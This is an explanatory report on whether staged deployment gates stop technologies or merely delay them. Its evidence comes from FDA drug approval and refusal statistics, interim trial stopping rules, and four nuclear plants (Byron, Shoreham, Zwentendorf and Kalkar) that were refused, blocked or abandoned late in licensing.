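# Do staged deployment gates halt technologies or only slow them?

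## What is a deployment gate, and what would count as halting a technology?

A deployment gate is a formal point in a technology's rollout where someone with authority decides whether the next stage may begin. A stage is the period of work or limited use between two gates. New medicines go through a series of trials before a regulator decides whether they can be sold. Nuclear power stations need licences, large companies review their own projects before releasing more money, and several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published policies that tie the release of a new model to the results of safety tests. The usual argument for gates is that they let someone stop a dangerous product before many people depend on it. Judging from their record whether gates stop technologies or mostly delay them requires careful definitions.

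The driving test is a familiar example of a gate. In the first stage, a learner drives under supervision. An examiner then watches the learner drive and decides whether they may drive alone. A learner who fails keeps practising and books another test.

### How gates differ

Gates vary first in who decides. A driving examiner has nothing to gain from a pass, while the managers at a company's internal review may have promised the product to their own superiors. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, argues in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that people blame regulators who approve something that goes wrong, give them little credit when it goes well, and rarely hold them to account for refusing something good. If this is right, independent gatekeepers are biased towards refusing approval.

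Gates also differ in how much evidence the gatekeeper demands and who produces it. A driving examiner watches the candidate drive, while a drug regulator mostly reviews results from trials that the manufacturer ran.

Gates also differ in their default, what happens if the gatekeeper does nothing. A learner driver can't get a licence without passing a test, so if the examiner is off sick, the learner has to wait. Under a notification rule, a firm tells the regulator what it plans to sell and may go ahead unless the regulator objects by a deadline. An overworked regulator therefore holds up products that need its approval but lets through those that only require notification.

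Gates also differ in whether their decisions can be reopened. Allowing retakes is humane for learner drivers, but it gives a gate that makes mistakes more chances to pass something unsafe. Suppose a gatekeeper wrongly passes an unsafe product one time in five, and each attempt is independent of the last. A developer allowed three attempts then has a 49% chance of getting the unsafe product through (1 − 0.8³). A right to withdraw approval later can reduce this risk, but only if the gatekeeper uses it.

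### Seven outcomes

A gate can lead to more than a yes or a no, and the outcomes differ mainly in how far a stop reaches.

| Outcome | What happens to the product | What happens to others of its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The next stage begins | They carry on |
| Pass with conditions | The next stage begins, with limits on users, places or uses | They carry on |
| Delay | The gatekeeper says no or not yet, and the same product passes later | They carry on |
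| Product halt | One product, or one firm's programme, stops for good | They carry on |
| Local halt | It stops in one country or region | The whole kind stops there and continues elsewhere |
| Technology halt | It stops everywhere | The whole kind stops everywhere for decades |
| Reversal | It leaves public use after people have begun to rely on it | They may stay or go |

Reversal describes when a technology was stopped, and the other kinds of halt describe how widely, so a country that shuts down its working nuclear plants has carried out both a reversal and a local halt. Delays and product halts are hard to tell apart at the time because a refused product may be resubmitted years later. Any count of recent halts therefore probably includes some delays that have not ended yet.

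### A refusal and a halt are different claims

A gatekeeper can refuse a technology without halting it, because whether it halts depends on what everyone does afterwards. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of AI incidents for systems that their owners had abandoned, and excluded many candidates because the system had come back. Uber suspended its self-driving vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the product.

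Technologies also stop advancing without a gate. In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined eleven long series of performance records, such as land speed and bridge span, and identified 18 plateaus by eye. They lasted from 5 to 53 years, with an average of 21. The longest, in the altitude record for crewed flight, began in 1970 and was still continuing when he wrote. The possible causes he lists include regulation, but also physical limits, changing prices and research money going elsewhere.

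Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology and law, describes a case in which a gate that did not exist seems to have deterred an industry. According to his *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people widely believed, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them.

Refusals and delays at single projects can still add up to something close to a local halt. According to AI Impacts, each doubling of nuclear capacity at first cut the cost of a new plant by a steady fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly. They also reduced the number of plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The high costs then discouraged further orders. Readers should bear in mind that the account's author thinks public support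 for present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", but the mechanism does not depend on that opinion.

A delay is not necessarily a failure. In *We can prevent progress*, Katja Grace distinguishes halting a technology from slowing it a lot, gives drug regulation as an obvious example of slowing, and says that slowing a lot would generally be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how people use the extra time. A year's delay is worth a good deal if someone uses it to find and fix a fault, but not much if the product arrives unchanged.

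### Why a low refusal rate settles little

A gate's refusal rate is the share of cases submitted to it that the gatekeeper turns down. It is easy to confuse with attrition, which is the share of all candidates that drop out at any point, including those that nobody submitted.

Suppose developers start work on 100 candidate products. They drop 60 early and submit the other 40. The gatekeeper approves 38 and refuses 2. The refusal rate is then 5% (2 of the 40 submitted), and the attrition rate is 62% (62 of the 100 started).

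The percentages would be the same whether the gate accounted for 2 lost products or 62. It accounts for 2 if the other 60 did not work or cost too much, and would have been dropped anyway. It accounts for 62 if the developers dropped all 60 because they knew the gatekeeper would never accept them. The percentages would also be the same if the gatekeeper were lax and approved nearly everything. And if the 2 refused products return with better evidence and pass, the gate has caused two delays and no halts, apart from any effect it had on the 60.

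So a high approval rate, which drug regulators also have, is weak evidence that a gate does nothing, and equally weak evidence that it deters bad products. Evidence from outside the gate would help, such as developers' own reasons for giving up or the fate of similar products in a place without a gate.

Chappidi and Singh provide a little evidence of the first sort. They also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems and collected 12 cases of abandoned projects, many of which ended before deployment. Respondents most often blamed development problems, such as data they could not label or a target they could not measure, followed by a lack of money, staff or computing power. They cited legal or regulatory concerns in only one of the 12 cases. This fits the scenario in which the 60 would have disappeared anyway. But the sample is tiny, and few respondents reported any formal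 process for deciding whether to build at all, so most of these projects faced little in the way of a gate. The survey also found five projects that went ahead even though respondents thought their organisation should have abandoned them.

### What the existing collections of cases can support

The largest collection is Maas's list of "paths untaken", which he described as holding about 160 candidate cases, many in need of much more analysis. The list mixes delay, restraint and abandonment after development, and Maas graded the strength of the restraint by his own judgement.

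His Verfassungsblog essay draws on the list, and the causes in it vary widely. Some ideas, like the flying shuttle in weaving, went unnoticed for millennia. Bureaucratic infighting delayed the Soviet missile programme. Treaties ended weather-control programmes from the Vietnam era, and cost and risk together ended work on the nuclear-powered aircraft. Hardly any of the causes is a gate in the strict sense; most are bans, treaties, budget decisions, rivalries or lost interest. The nearest to gates are a Soviet committee's decision to stop an early computer network called OGAS, and the decision of DARPA, the American military research agency, to end a ten-year programme on "machines that think". The essay does not describe a fixed checkpoint with a standard of evidence in either case.

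Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than the interests of the parties would predict, and that fear of the risks was sometimes the real motive. The cases show that people sometimes turn down powerful technologies, but not how often. Maas thinks the list is an undercount, since a project that someone considered and dropped may leave no record. The motives are also uncertain. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. Maas also warns against applying the lesson directly to AI. Past restraint came more easily where a technology needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, where one institution owned the work, or where the public disliked the idea, and he finds these features weak or missing in AI.

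AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies a narrower category. A "resisted temptation" is a case where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose a "promising potential example" to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished cases and a larger number of plausible ones that AI Impacts had not investigated, including airships, fracking and genetically modified crops.

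The three land in different places on the scale of outcomes:

- **Nuclear power** met a local halt in Italy, which banned it, while France went on building. Licensing gates exist here, but political decisions did much of the stopping.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, must pass an ethics board. They are rare, though at least 60 took place between 1970 and 2018. The first for a covid vaccine came after regulators had already approved several vaccines, so that one looks like a delay.
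- **Geoengineering**, here the scattering of particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet, comes closest to a technology halt, except that nobody had deployed it in the first place. Opposition from scientists and campaigners kept even small experiments from happening.

AI Impacts concludes from these cases that social norms restrain a technology most when enforceable rules back them, and that norms are usually local. Scientists have unusual influence early on, which can hold a technology back or advance it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The group most doubts whether anyone in its cases was really tempted to go ahead. For example, society would have gained a great deal from faster vaccines, but it is unclear how much of that gain Pfizer or Moderna could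 have captured.

A smaller survey, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), looked for cases where private actors restrained themselves with little government involvement. It found six cases somewhat like AI development, including the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering experiments.

Two collections of cancelled computer systems record the stage at which each stopped. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated decision systems that public bodies, mostly in Europe and North America, had paused or cancelled. Of these, 31 stopped after they were in use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development, while bans or moratoriums pre-empted the other 18. Only about 15% of the stops came at the end of a pilot, which is the natural place for a gate. Of the 91 abandoned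 systems in Chappidi and Singh's collection, 77 had already reached deployment.

These figures would show mostly late stops even if most stops came early, because of how the studies found their cases. Redden and colleagues asked experts and searched public documents, and Chappidi and Singh started from a database of incidents. Both methods are likely to miss systems abandoned during development, which have no users to complain about them and seldom make the news.

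All of these collections start with things that stopped, but calculating a rate requires starting with everything that might have stopped. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review by Maas, contains a rare count of that kind, for nuclear weapons. At one time or another, 69 states with reactors appeared able to pursue a bomb. Ten got one, 7 ran a programme and abandoned it, and there is evidence that between 14 and 23 considered trying and decided against it. Of the 17 states that ran a programme, 7 (41%) gave up. If the states that considered the idea and declined are included, the share that held back rises to between 68% and 75%. The other 29 to 38 states, if the groups do not overlap, have no recorded decision either way.

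## How often do drug regulators stop a drug, and how often do they only delay it?

Drug regulation is one of the few fields where researchers can count everything that reached a gate, not only what stopped there. No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so each attempt produces an application and a decision. Some proposals for regulating AI models copy this system. At the approval decision, delays and lasting refusals are about equally common. Far more drugs are dropped earlier, during trials, usually by the company.

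### The American sequence

A company that has finished its laboratory and animal tests must submit a request to the FDA before it tries a drug in people. The agency received more than 3,000 of these requests in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The trial may begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days and a research ethics board approves it. The FDA calls an objection a clinical hold, and it can also impose one on a trial that is already running. It explains what is missing or too risky, and the company may go ahead once the agency accepts its answer. A hold is therefore a delay, unless the company has no good answer or gives up.

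Trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients. Phase 3 measures benefits and side effects in larger groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA comments on the trial plans and can put any trial on hold, but it doesn't formally approve a drug's move from one phase to the next. The company decides whether to pay for the next phase.

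Once it has the results, the company applies for approval. The FDA can refuse to begin reviewing an application that is too incomplete, as it did with 73 of the 1,180 new drug applications (6.2%) examined in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. Otherwise it aims to finish its review by a target date agreed with the industry, whose fees help to pay for the reviews. If the FDA misses the target, the drug isn't automatically approved, and the company waits longer. The median time to approval in the 2025 financial year was 8 months for priority applications, which are for drugs that promise a significant improvement for a serious condition, and 12 months for standard ones, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

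| Point in the sequence | Who can stop the drug | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Request to begin human trials | The FDA, with a hold, or an ethics board | After 30 days the FDA's silence counts as consent; the ethics board's does not |
| During a trial | The company, the FDA or the ethics board | The trial continues |
| Between phases | Mostly the company | The drug goes no further |
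| Approval decision | The FDA | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | The FDA, through a withdrawal procedure, or the company | The drug stays on sale |

### What happened to 302 new drugs

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) provides the most useful count of outcomes. Sacks works at the FDA, and the team could read both the agency's internal and published reviews. They began with 332 drugs whose active ingredients were new to the American market and whose makers first applied between October 2000 and September 2012. They removed 23 that were not treatments, such as contrast dyes for scans, and 7 that companies withdrew before a decision, then followed the other 302 until June 2013. The study did not cover biological products, such as antibodies, which mostly go through a different type of application.

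| Outcome by June 2013 | Drugs | Share of the 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first attempt | 151 | 50% |
| Refused, then approved | 71 | 24% |
| Refused, resubmitted, still not approved | 16 | 5% |
| Refused and not resubmitted | 64 | 21% |

The FDA turned down 151 of the 302 drugs at first but later approved 71 of those (47%), which brought total approvals to 222 (73.5%). It had not approved the other 80 (53%) when the study ended. For the 71 that were delayed, the median delay was 435 days, or about 14 months, and the range was 47 days to six and a half years. Some of the 80 were probably long delays too, since a company that the FDA turned down in early 2013 had only a few months to resubmit before the study ended.

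Companies resubmitted 87 drugs for the same use, and the FDA approved 71 of them (82%), 55 on the second review. Most of the lasting stops were drugs that the FDA refused once and the company didn't resubmit. These 64 drugs might not have done as well as the others if their makers had tried again, because companies with a fixable problem are more likely to resubmit.

Whether a problem could be fixed depended a good deal on what kind of problem the FDA had found. Sacks and colleagues report what happened to drugs with only efficacy problems and to drugs with only safety problems. The other two rows below are calculated from their totals by subtraction.

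| What the FDA found inadequate | Drugs refused at first | Approved later |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Both efficacy and safety | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Neither (manufacturing or labelling) | 23 | 19 (83%) |

Doubts about safety were easier to overcome than doubts about whether the drug worked. A company can often deal with a side effect by adding a warning, restricting who takes the drug or monitoring patients, but it can't do much about a drug that has no effect. But for 11 of the refused drugs, more patients had died on the new drug than on whatever the trial compared it with, and the FDA approved none of those 11 during the study.

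The FDA refused many drugs because it couldn't tell whether they were good, rather than because it had found them to be bad. In 24 cases the company had not established the right dose. In 20, the trials measured an unsuitable outcome. Some cancer trials, for instance, showed that a drug held back the disease for longer but not that patients lived longer. Results on different outcomes conflicted for 20 drugs, 17 seemed to work only in some trials, places or groups of patients, and 11 had been tested in the wrong population. One drug could have several of these faults. Sacks and colleagues regard some of the faults as preventable, since a company could have explored doses properly before starting phase 3. FDA reviewers classified the faults by consensus, and outsiders might have classified some differently.

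The FDA's standard for approval also depends on what other treatments are available. The agency approved 68% of priority drugs at the first attempt (72 of 106) and 40% of standard ones (79 of 196). First-attempt approval rates ranged from 72% for cancer drugs to 31% for lung and allergy drugs. Twenty drugs had beaten a placebo, but the FDA turned them down because they looked worse than the usual treatment. A gatekeeper that compares new products with existing ones will let through riskier products where no alternative exists.

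### Newer figures and the published refusal letters

The first-time approval rate may have risen since then, but by less than the FDA's published figure suggests. The FDA reports that 39 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025 (85%) passed at the first attempt. This leaves out every drug that it refused and had not yet approved. Its drug centre sent 19 refusal letters that year, covering 18 novel drugs. If all 18 were facing their first decision, 39 of 57 first decisions were approvals, or 68%. If the FDA had already refused some of them in earlier years, the true share is higher. Either way, the share is above the 50% that Sacks and colleagues found, but it covers a single year and includes biological products. The results also differ between fields. *US FDA Inconsistency?*, from the trade publisher Citeline, reports more refusal letters than approvals for novel neuroscience drugs in 2025.

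A longer series in the FDA's report to Congress covers all new drug and biological applications, including those for new versions of old drugs. For applications received in the financial years 2015 to 2024, the share approved at the first attempt was between 69% and 89% for priority applications and between 50% and 68% for standard ones. The FDA describes these figures in one passage as shares of the applications filed and in another as shares of those approved. If the second description is correct, the figures overstate the first-time approval rate, because they leave out applications that were never approved.

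When the FDA will not approve an application "in its current form", it sends a complete response letter. According to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, each letter describes the faults and may recommend ways to fix them, so the usual form of refusal leaves room for the applicant to try again. The FDA began publishing these letters in a central database in July 2025.

Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) counted manufacturing problems in 150 of the first 202 letters the FDA published. But every letter in that batch concerned a product that the FDA later approved, as Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The batch therefore excludes drugs that were never approved. It will also overrepresent refusals over manufacturing or labelling alone, because these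 were the easiest to reverse in the older data.

The FDA later added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It suspended publication in April 2026, after an anonymous drug company petitioned against it, and resumed in July. The consultancy RSM, which has reviewed more than 300 letters, gives this history in *Insights from FDA complete response letters* (2026). Among 219 products that the FDA eventually approved, RSM found that manufacturing was again the most common fault, with 90 refusals. The median time from letter to approval was 1.5 years and the average was over 2.4 years. When manufacturing was the main problem, the median was more than 21 months, so even a fixable fault can delay a drug by nearly two years. These figures don't show that about 70% of refusals (219 of 300) are only delays, because the FDA chose which letters to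 publish first.

Canada's drug regulator stops drugs mostly without formally rejecting them, so counting only rejections would miss nearly all of its effect. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that the country's health department considered 272 new active substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022 and approved 257 (94%). Companies withdrew 13 of the other 15, including 11 after the regulator had found faults in the data that would have ruled out approval.

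### Most drugs stop before the approval decision

Roughly 50% of the drugs that enter phase 1 go on to phase 2, 34% of those go on to phase 3, and 52% of those are approved. Overall, about 9% of the drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first phase to test whether the drug works.

Estimates of the share of drugs entering trials that are eventually approved vary widely. Sacks and colleagues cite an older figure of one in six. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, give 10% as the usual industry benchmark, but criticise earlier studies for covering short periods and for biases in how they combined the trial phases. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026) cites an analysis that puts recent success at around 5%. In all of these estimates, most drugs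 fail. Sample sizes also vary widely. *Need for NAMs*, a synthesis of 25 publications on drugs that entered trials from 1963 onward, includes datasets of 58 to 21,143 compounds. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, finds that success rates are holding steady across the industry, while development times have returned to their longest of the past decade.

Little of this attrition happens at the approval gate. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials and 10 reach the market. If the FDA eventually approves 73.5% of the drugs submitted to it, companies must have submitted about 14, and about 4 failed there. Those 4 are only 4% of the 90 drugs lost. If the success rate is 5% or one in six instead, the share is 2% or 7%. The calculation combines figures from different periods, so it gives only an order of magnitude, but in each case well over nine in ten of the lost drugs drop out before the approval decision.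 A clinical hold ends some of them, but in most cases the company decides to stop after reviewing its results and budget.

Those company decisions don't all reflect bad results. *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success* reports that commercial reasons, such as streamlining a company's portfolio, played a part in up to a third of the phase 1 and 2 trials that ended early between 2005 and 2010. Xtalks describes a second analysis, which found that terminations of industry-sponsored phase 2 and 3 trials roughly doubled from 2013 to 2023, with more late-stage trials ending for business reasons. A company can end one trial and keep developing the drug, so neither figure directly measures how many drugs were abandoned.

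Some of these decisions still result from the approval gate, because companies pay for phase 3 trials largely to produce the evidence the FDA requires. Attrition figures alone can't show how many of the decisions do.

### Deciding in advance when to stop a trial

In a typical phase 3 trial, the company, the doctors and the patients don't know who is receiving the new drug. Many trials therefore have an independent board of doctors and statisticians who can look at the results while the trial is running. Before the trial starts, the organisers write down when the board will look and how strong a result would justify stopping. After each look, the board recommends stopping or continuing. The company formally makes the decision, but ignoring the board's advice would be hard to defend.

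Fixing the boundary in advance keeps repeated checks from raising the risk of a false positive. Results fluctuate as patients join, so someone who checks often enough will eventually see a good result by chance. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance that a drug with no effect will appear to have one. If they apply that 5% threshold both halfway through and at the end, the chance rises to about 8%. One common remedy, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, is very strict early and close to normal at the end. With two checks, the halfway result must be one that chance alone would produce less than about 0.5% of the time. The final threshold is about 4.8%, which keeps the overall risk at 5%.

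Suppose a trial will enrol 1,000 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, and the board checks the results from the first 500. Of the 250 patients in each group, 50 have died on the placebo and 30 on the drug. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least this large would appear about 1.5% of the time. That is above the 0.5% boundary, so the trial continues, though someone without a rule might well have stopped it and announced success. If 27 or fewer patients on the drug had died, the result would have crossed the boundary.

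Trials can also have a boundary for harm, which often requires less evidence because few people would insist on near certainty before protecting patients. A third kind of boundary stops a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end.

The FDA is similarly strict about final results. *Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products* describes NurOwn, BrainStorm Cell Therapeutics' stem cell treatment for the nerve disease ALS. The phase 3 trial missed its preset goals, and the company then analysed only the patients who had started with milder disease. The FDA found this analysis inadequate, which contributed to its refusal to approve the treatment. A company that checks enough subgroups could find an apparent success in almost any failed trial.

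### After approval, the default favours the drug

Once a drug is on sale, it stays on sale by default. The FDA has to make a case for removing it, often against a company that earns money from it and patients who believe it helps them.

Of the 222 approved drugs in the study by Sacks and colleagues, only one left the market for safety reasons during the study period. The painkiller valdecoxib was withdrawn in 2005 over serious heart and skin reactions. This could mean that the approval process screened out nearly all the dangerous drugs, or that approved drugs are hard to remove. Sacks and colleagues note that even large trials can miss rare side effects, and that the FDA often responds to new findings by changing the label. There was also little time for problems to emerge in drugs approved near the end of the period.

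Companies are often late with studies that are due after approval. Of 220 novel drugs approved between 2015 and 2019, 62 came with a requirement to carry out studies in children. Companies were late with 65 of the 137 required studies (47%), according to *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*. By then they already have approval and sales, so they have less reason to hurry.

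This matters most for accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market on provisional evidence. The company usually shows that the drug affects something that should predict a benefit, and must then run a confirmatory trial to show the benefit itself. Vanrafia, which the FDA approved this way in 2025, reduces protein in the urine of people with a kidney disease. Lower protein is a sign that their kidneys might keep working, which is the benefit patients care about.

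Accelerated approval can also turn a refusal into a short delay. In May 2025, the FDA refused elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, which is rare and life-threatening. Citeline's *Complete Response Letters* reports that the refusal letter outlined a route to accelerated approval and that the maker reapplied on that basis. The FDA approved the drug as Forzinity before the end of the year.

Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. It was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011. The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, reported in 2019 and found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the agency held a public hearing two years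 later. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, after Makena had been on sale for twelve years.

Makena shows how slow the withdrawal procedure could be even when a large trial was negative and the regulator wanted the drug off the market. It is one contested case, so it can't show how often accelerated approvals end this way. Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't conduct it with due diligence.

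## What happened when nuclear plants were built before the final licence was granted?

An electricity company that fails at the last gate for a nuclear plant can lose a finished power station, whereas a drug company that fails at the approval gate loses what it spent on trials. At least three finished plants never went into commercial service: Shoreham in New York, Zwentendorf in Austria and Kalkar in Germany. The decisive opposition came from voters or from a county or state government. A licensing board of the American safety regulator turned down a fourth plant, Byron in Illinois, but the refusal lasted only nine months.

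### Two licences for one plant

Under the traditional American system, a company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC grants the construction permit after reviewing the design, even if some safety questions are still open, as long as it has reasonable assurance that the company will resolve them. The company then builds the plant and applies for the operating licence, which requires the NRC to be satisfied with the plant as built. If someone contests the application, a licensing board of administrative judges holds hearings. In the 1980s the losing side could take the board's decision to an appeal board.

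The second gate therefore comes after the company has spent most of the money. By default the plant waits, which is expensive because the company has to pay its staff and lenders while it has no electricity to sell.

There seems to be no published count of the operating licences the NRC has refused, so the refusal rate can't be compared with the one for drugs. Because the four plants here are famous cases, they can't show how common late refusals are, but they can show how a late refusal works and what makes it last.

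### Byron: the regulator refused, then agreed

Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois electricity company, was building two reactors at Byron. NRC rules required it to have inspectors check all safety-related work, but let it delegate the checking to its contractors. In early 1982, with much of the plant built, an NRC team found faults in how the contractors had tested and certified their inspectors. The team found no serious construction defects, but the contractors' inspectors could have missed some if they weren't qualified.

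The company responded by having properly certified inspectors recheck work that a sample of the original inspectors had approved in their first 90 days. An original inspector counted as competent if the new one agreed with at least 95% of their decisions about measurable features, such as dimensions, and at least 90% of their visual judgements of welds. If an inspector fell short, the company rechecked the next 90 days of their work. After a second failure, it rechecked everything else they had inspected in that area and increased the sample of inspectors by 50%.

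The licensing board refused the operating licence on 13 January 1984, before the final results were in. According to a filing from the NRC (1984), the board had ruled for the company on seven of the eight disputed issues. On the eighth, the quality of the inspections, it found that the company had not met its burden of proof. Its doubts centred on the electrical and piping contractors, because the company was rechecking only part of their work. These doubts were enough for a refusal, even though the board had no proof that anyone had built the plant badly.

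*Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (Fitzgerald, 1985) attaches the appeal board's account of what followed. The appeal board agreed that the evidence had been too weak for a licence, but held that the licensing board should have waited for the final results, and ordered a new hearing. At that hearing, Commonwealth Edison showed that every sampled inspector from the two contractors and a testing laboratory had met the 95% standard, but five had failed the standard for welds. One of the five, from the laboratory, failed a second time, so the company checked every other weld inspector there whose work it could still reach, and they all passed.

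The firm that had designed the plant then assessed the faults found in the rechecking and concluded that none affected safety. The firm had an interest in the result, but the licensing board examined its methods and accepted them. The board authorised both operating licences on 16 October 1984, and the appeal board upheld the decision in December.

Byron is a good example of regulators using a gate to demand and get better evidence, but the delay was probably longer than necessary. The results of the rechecking were available in February 1984, a month after the refusal, and the appeal and new hearing took up much of the remaining time.

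### Shoreham: the county refused to plan an evacuation

The Long Island Lighting Company expected to open a reactor at Shoreham by 1973 for between $65 million and $75 million, according to the local newspaper, Newsday. It finished the plant in 1984. The Long Island Power Authority puts the final cost at nearly $5.5 billion, about 85 times the lower estimate. Some of the increase came from the company's decision to enlarge the plant during the project.

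NRC rules at the time required state and local governments to take part in evacuation planning. In 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, voted 15 to 1 that people could not safely leave the area in an accident. Long Island is narrow, and many residents would have had to drive towards New York City. The county then refused to take part in emergency planning, and the state later did the same (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fission Stories #74*). Neither had licensing power, but the NRC would not issue a licence without an agreed plan, so their refusal worked as a veto.

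A federal appeals court made emergency planning harder for the NRC to disregard by ruling that the agency could not license a reactor until it had offered a hearing on the results of emergency exercises (Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, 1984).

In October 1987 the NRC removed the veto by dropping the rule that state and local governments had to participate. The state responded by stepping up its efforts to close the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. In 1989 Governor Mario Cuomo and LILCO's chairman agreed that a state agency would buy the plant for one dollar and close it. The NRC granted the operating licence about six weeks later. New York surrendered the licence and dismantled the plant, which had run only in tests.

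The agreement left LILCO's customers to pay most of the cost, which Newsday puts at $6 billion by 1994. This helps explain why the company would give up a working reactor that was about to get its licence. The state was able to stop the plant by offering its owner a deal, without relying on a gate.

### Zwentendorf: a referendum on a finished plant

In 1970, Austria began building a 700-megawatt plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, as the first of six planned plants. Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist writing in a newspaper column, gives the plant's cost as 8 billion schillings, or about a billion dollars at the time of writing.

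Protests grew from 1974, during construction. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a history by the Austrian museum hdgö, describes how the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, first tried to win over individual members of parliament from the opposition People's Party. When that failed, he called a referendum. The People's Party, which had favoured nuclear power, turned against the plant. Kreisky then hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no.

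On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against starting the Zwentendorf reactor by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, according to the plant's website. The margin was 29,469 votes, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had voted the other way. Some voters were probably voting on Kreisky, so the result is weak evidence of what Austrians thought about the reactor's safety.

Within six weeks of the narrow result, on 15 December, parliament banned all production of electricity from nuclear fission. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998), from an anti-nuclear campaign group, calls this the first national law of its kind. Kreisky and the government that followed still looked for a way to open the plant, and gave up only after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. A year later, Meadows wrote that the plant was still loaded with fuel and ready to start, and that the most popular plan was to turn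 it into a museum of obsolete technology.

### Kalkar: the last permit never came

The fast breeder at Kalkar, near Germany's border with the Netherlands, was a reactor meant to produce more plutonium fuel than it consumed. Its supporters hoped it would make Germany less dependent on imported energy. The planners began with a fixed price of 500 million marks. According to KuLaDig's *Kernkraftwerk Schneller Brüter Kalkar* (2012), an entry in a German database of cultural heritage, the cost had reached 1.7 billion by 1972 and about 7 billion when the builders finished in 1985.

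German law split the approval of the Kalkar reactor into a series of partial permits. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia issued them under the supervision of the federal government, which could give it instructions. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the state granted the first partial construction permit on 18 December 1972. The law required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". Because that standard changes as knowledge does, an early permit did not guarantee that the builders would get the later ones.

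By the time they had finished, the state government had turned against the reactor, but federal safety experts had not. Morgenstern (1987), in *Kalkar Nuclear Power Plant (SNR-300)*, reports that two federal advisory bodies, on reactor safety and on radiation protection, voted at the beginning of April 1986 in favour of loading the first fuel. The Chernobyl accident happened three weeks later. In July the state announced that it would not issue the permit for the remaining construction work and fuel loading, citing technical problems, according to ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese encyclopaedia of nuclear energy. But KuLaDig dates the state's open opposition to before Chernobyl, so the accident probably hardened a decision that the state had already largely made.

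In April 1988 the federal environment minister formally instructed the state to restart licensing and to stop commissioning expert reports that compared Kalkar with Chernobyl. The state challenged the instruction in the Constitutional Court and lost on every point in May 1990. A week later it announced a detailed study of emergency planning and evacuation, subjects on which the federal government had no power to instruct it. The state could keep finding such subjects indefinitely, and it never had to issue a final refusal, because the reactor couldn't start without the permit.

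Meanwhile the idle reactor cost 105 million marks a year, or roughly 600 million between its completion and March 1991, when the federal research minister ended the project. He blamed the state's refusal to issue the licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nuclear Energy Plan Shelved*. But KuLaDig notes that the operators had also lost interest, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and Germany turned out to have more uranium than they had thought, so a more determined owner might have held out longer.

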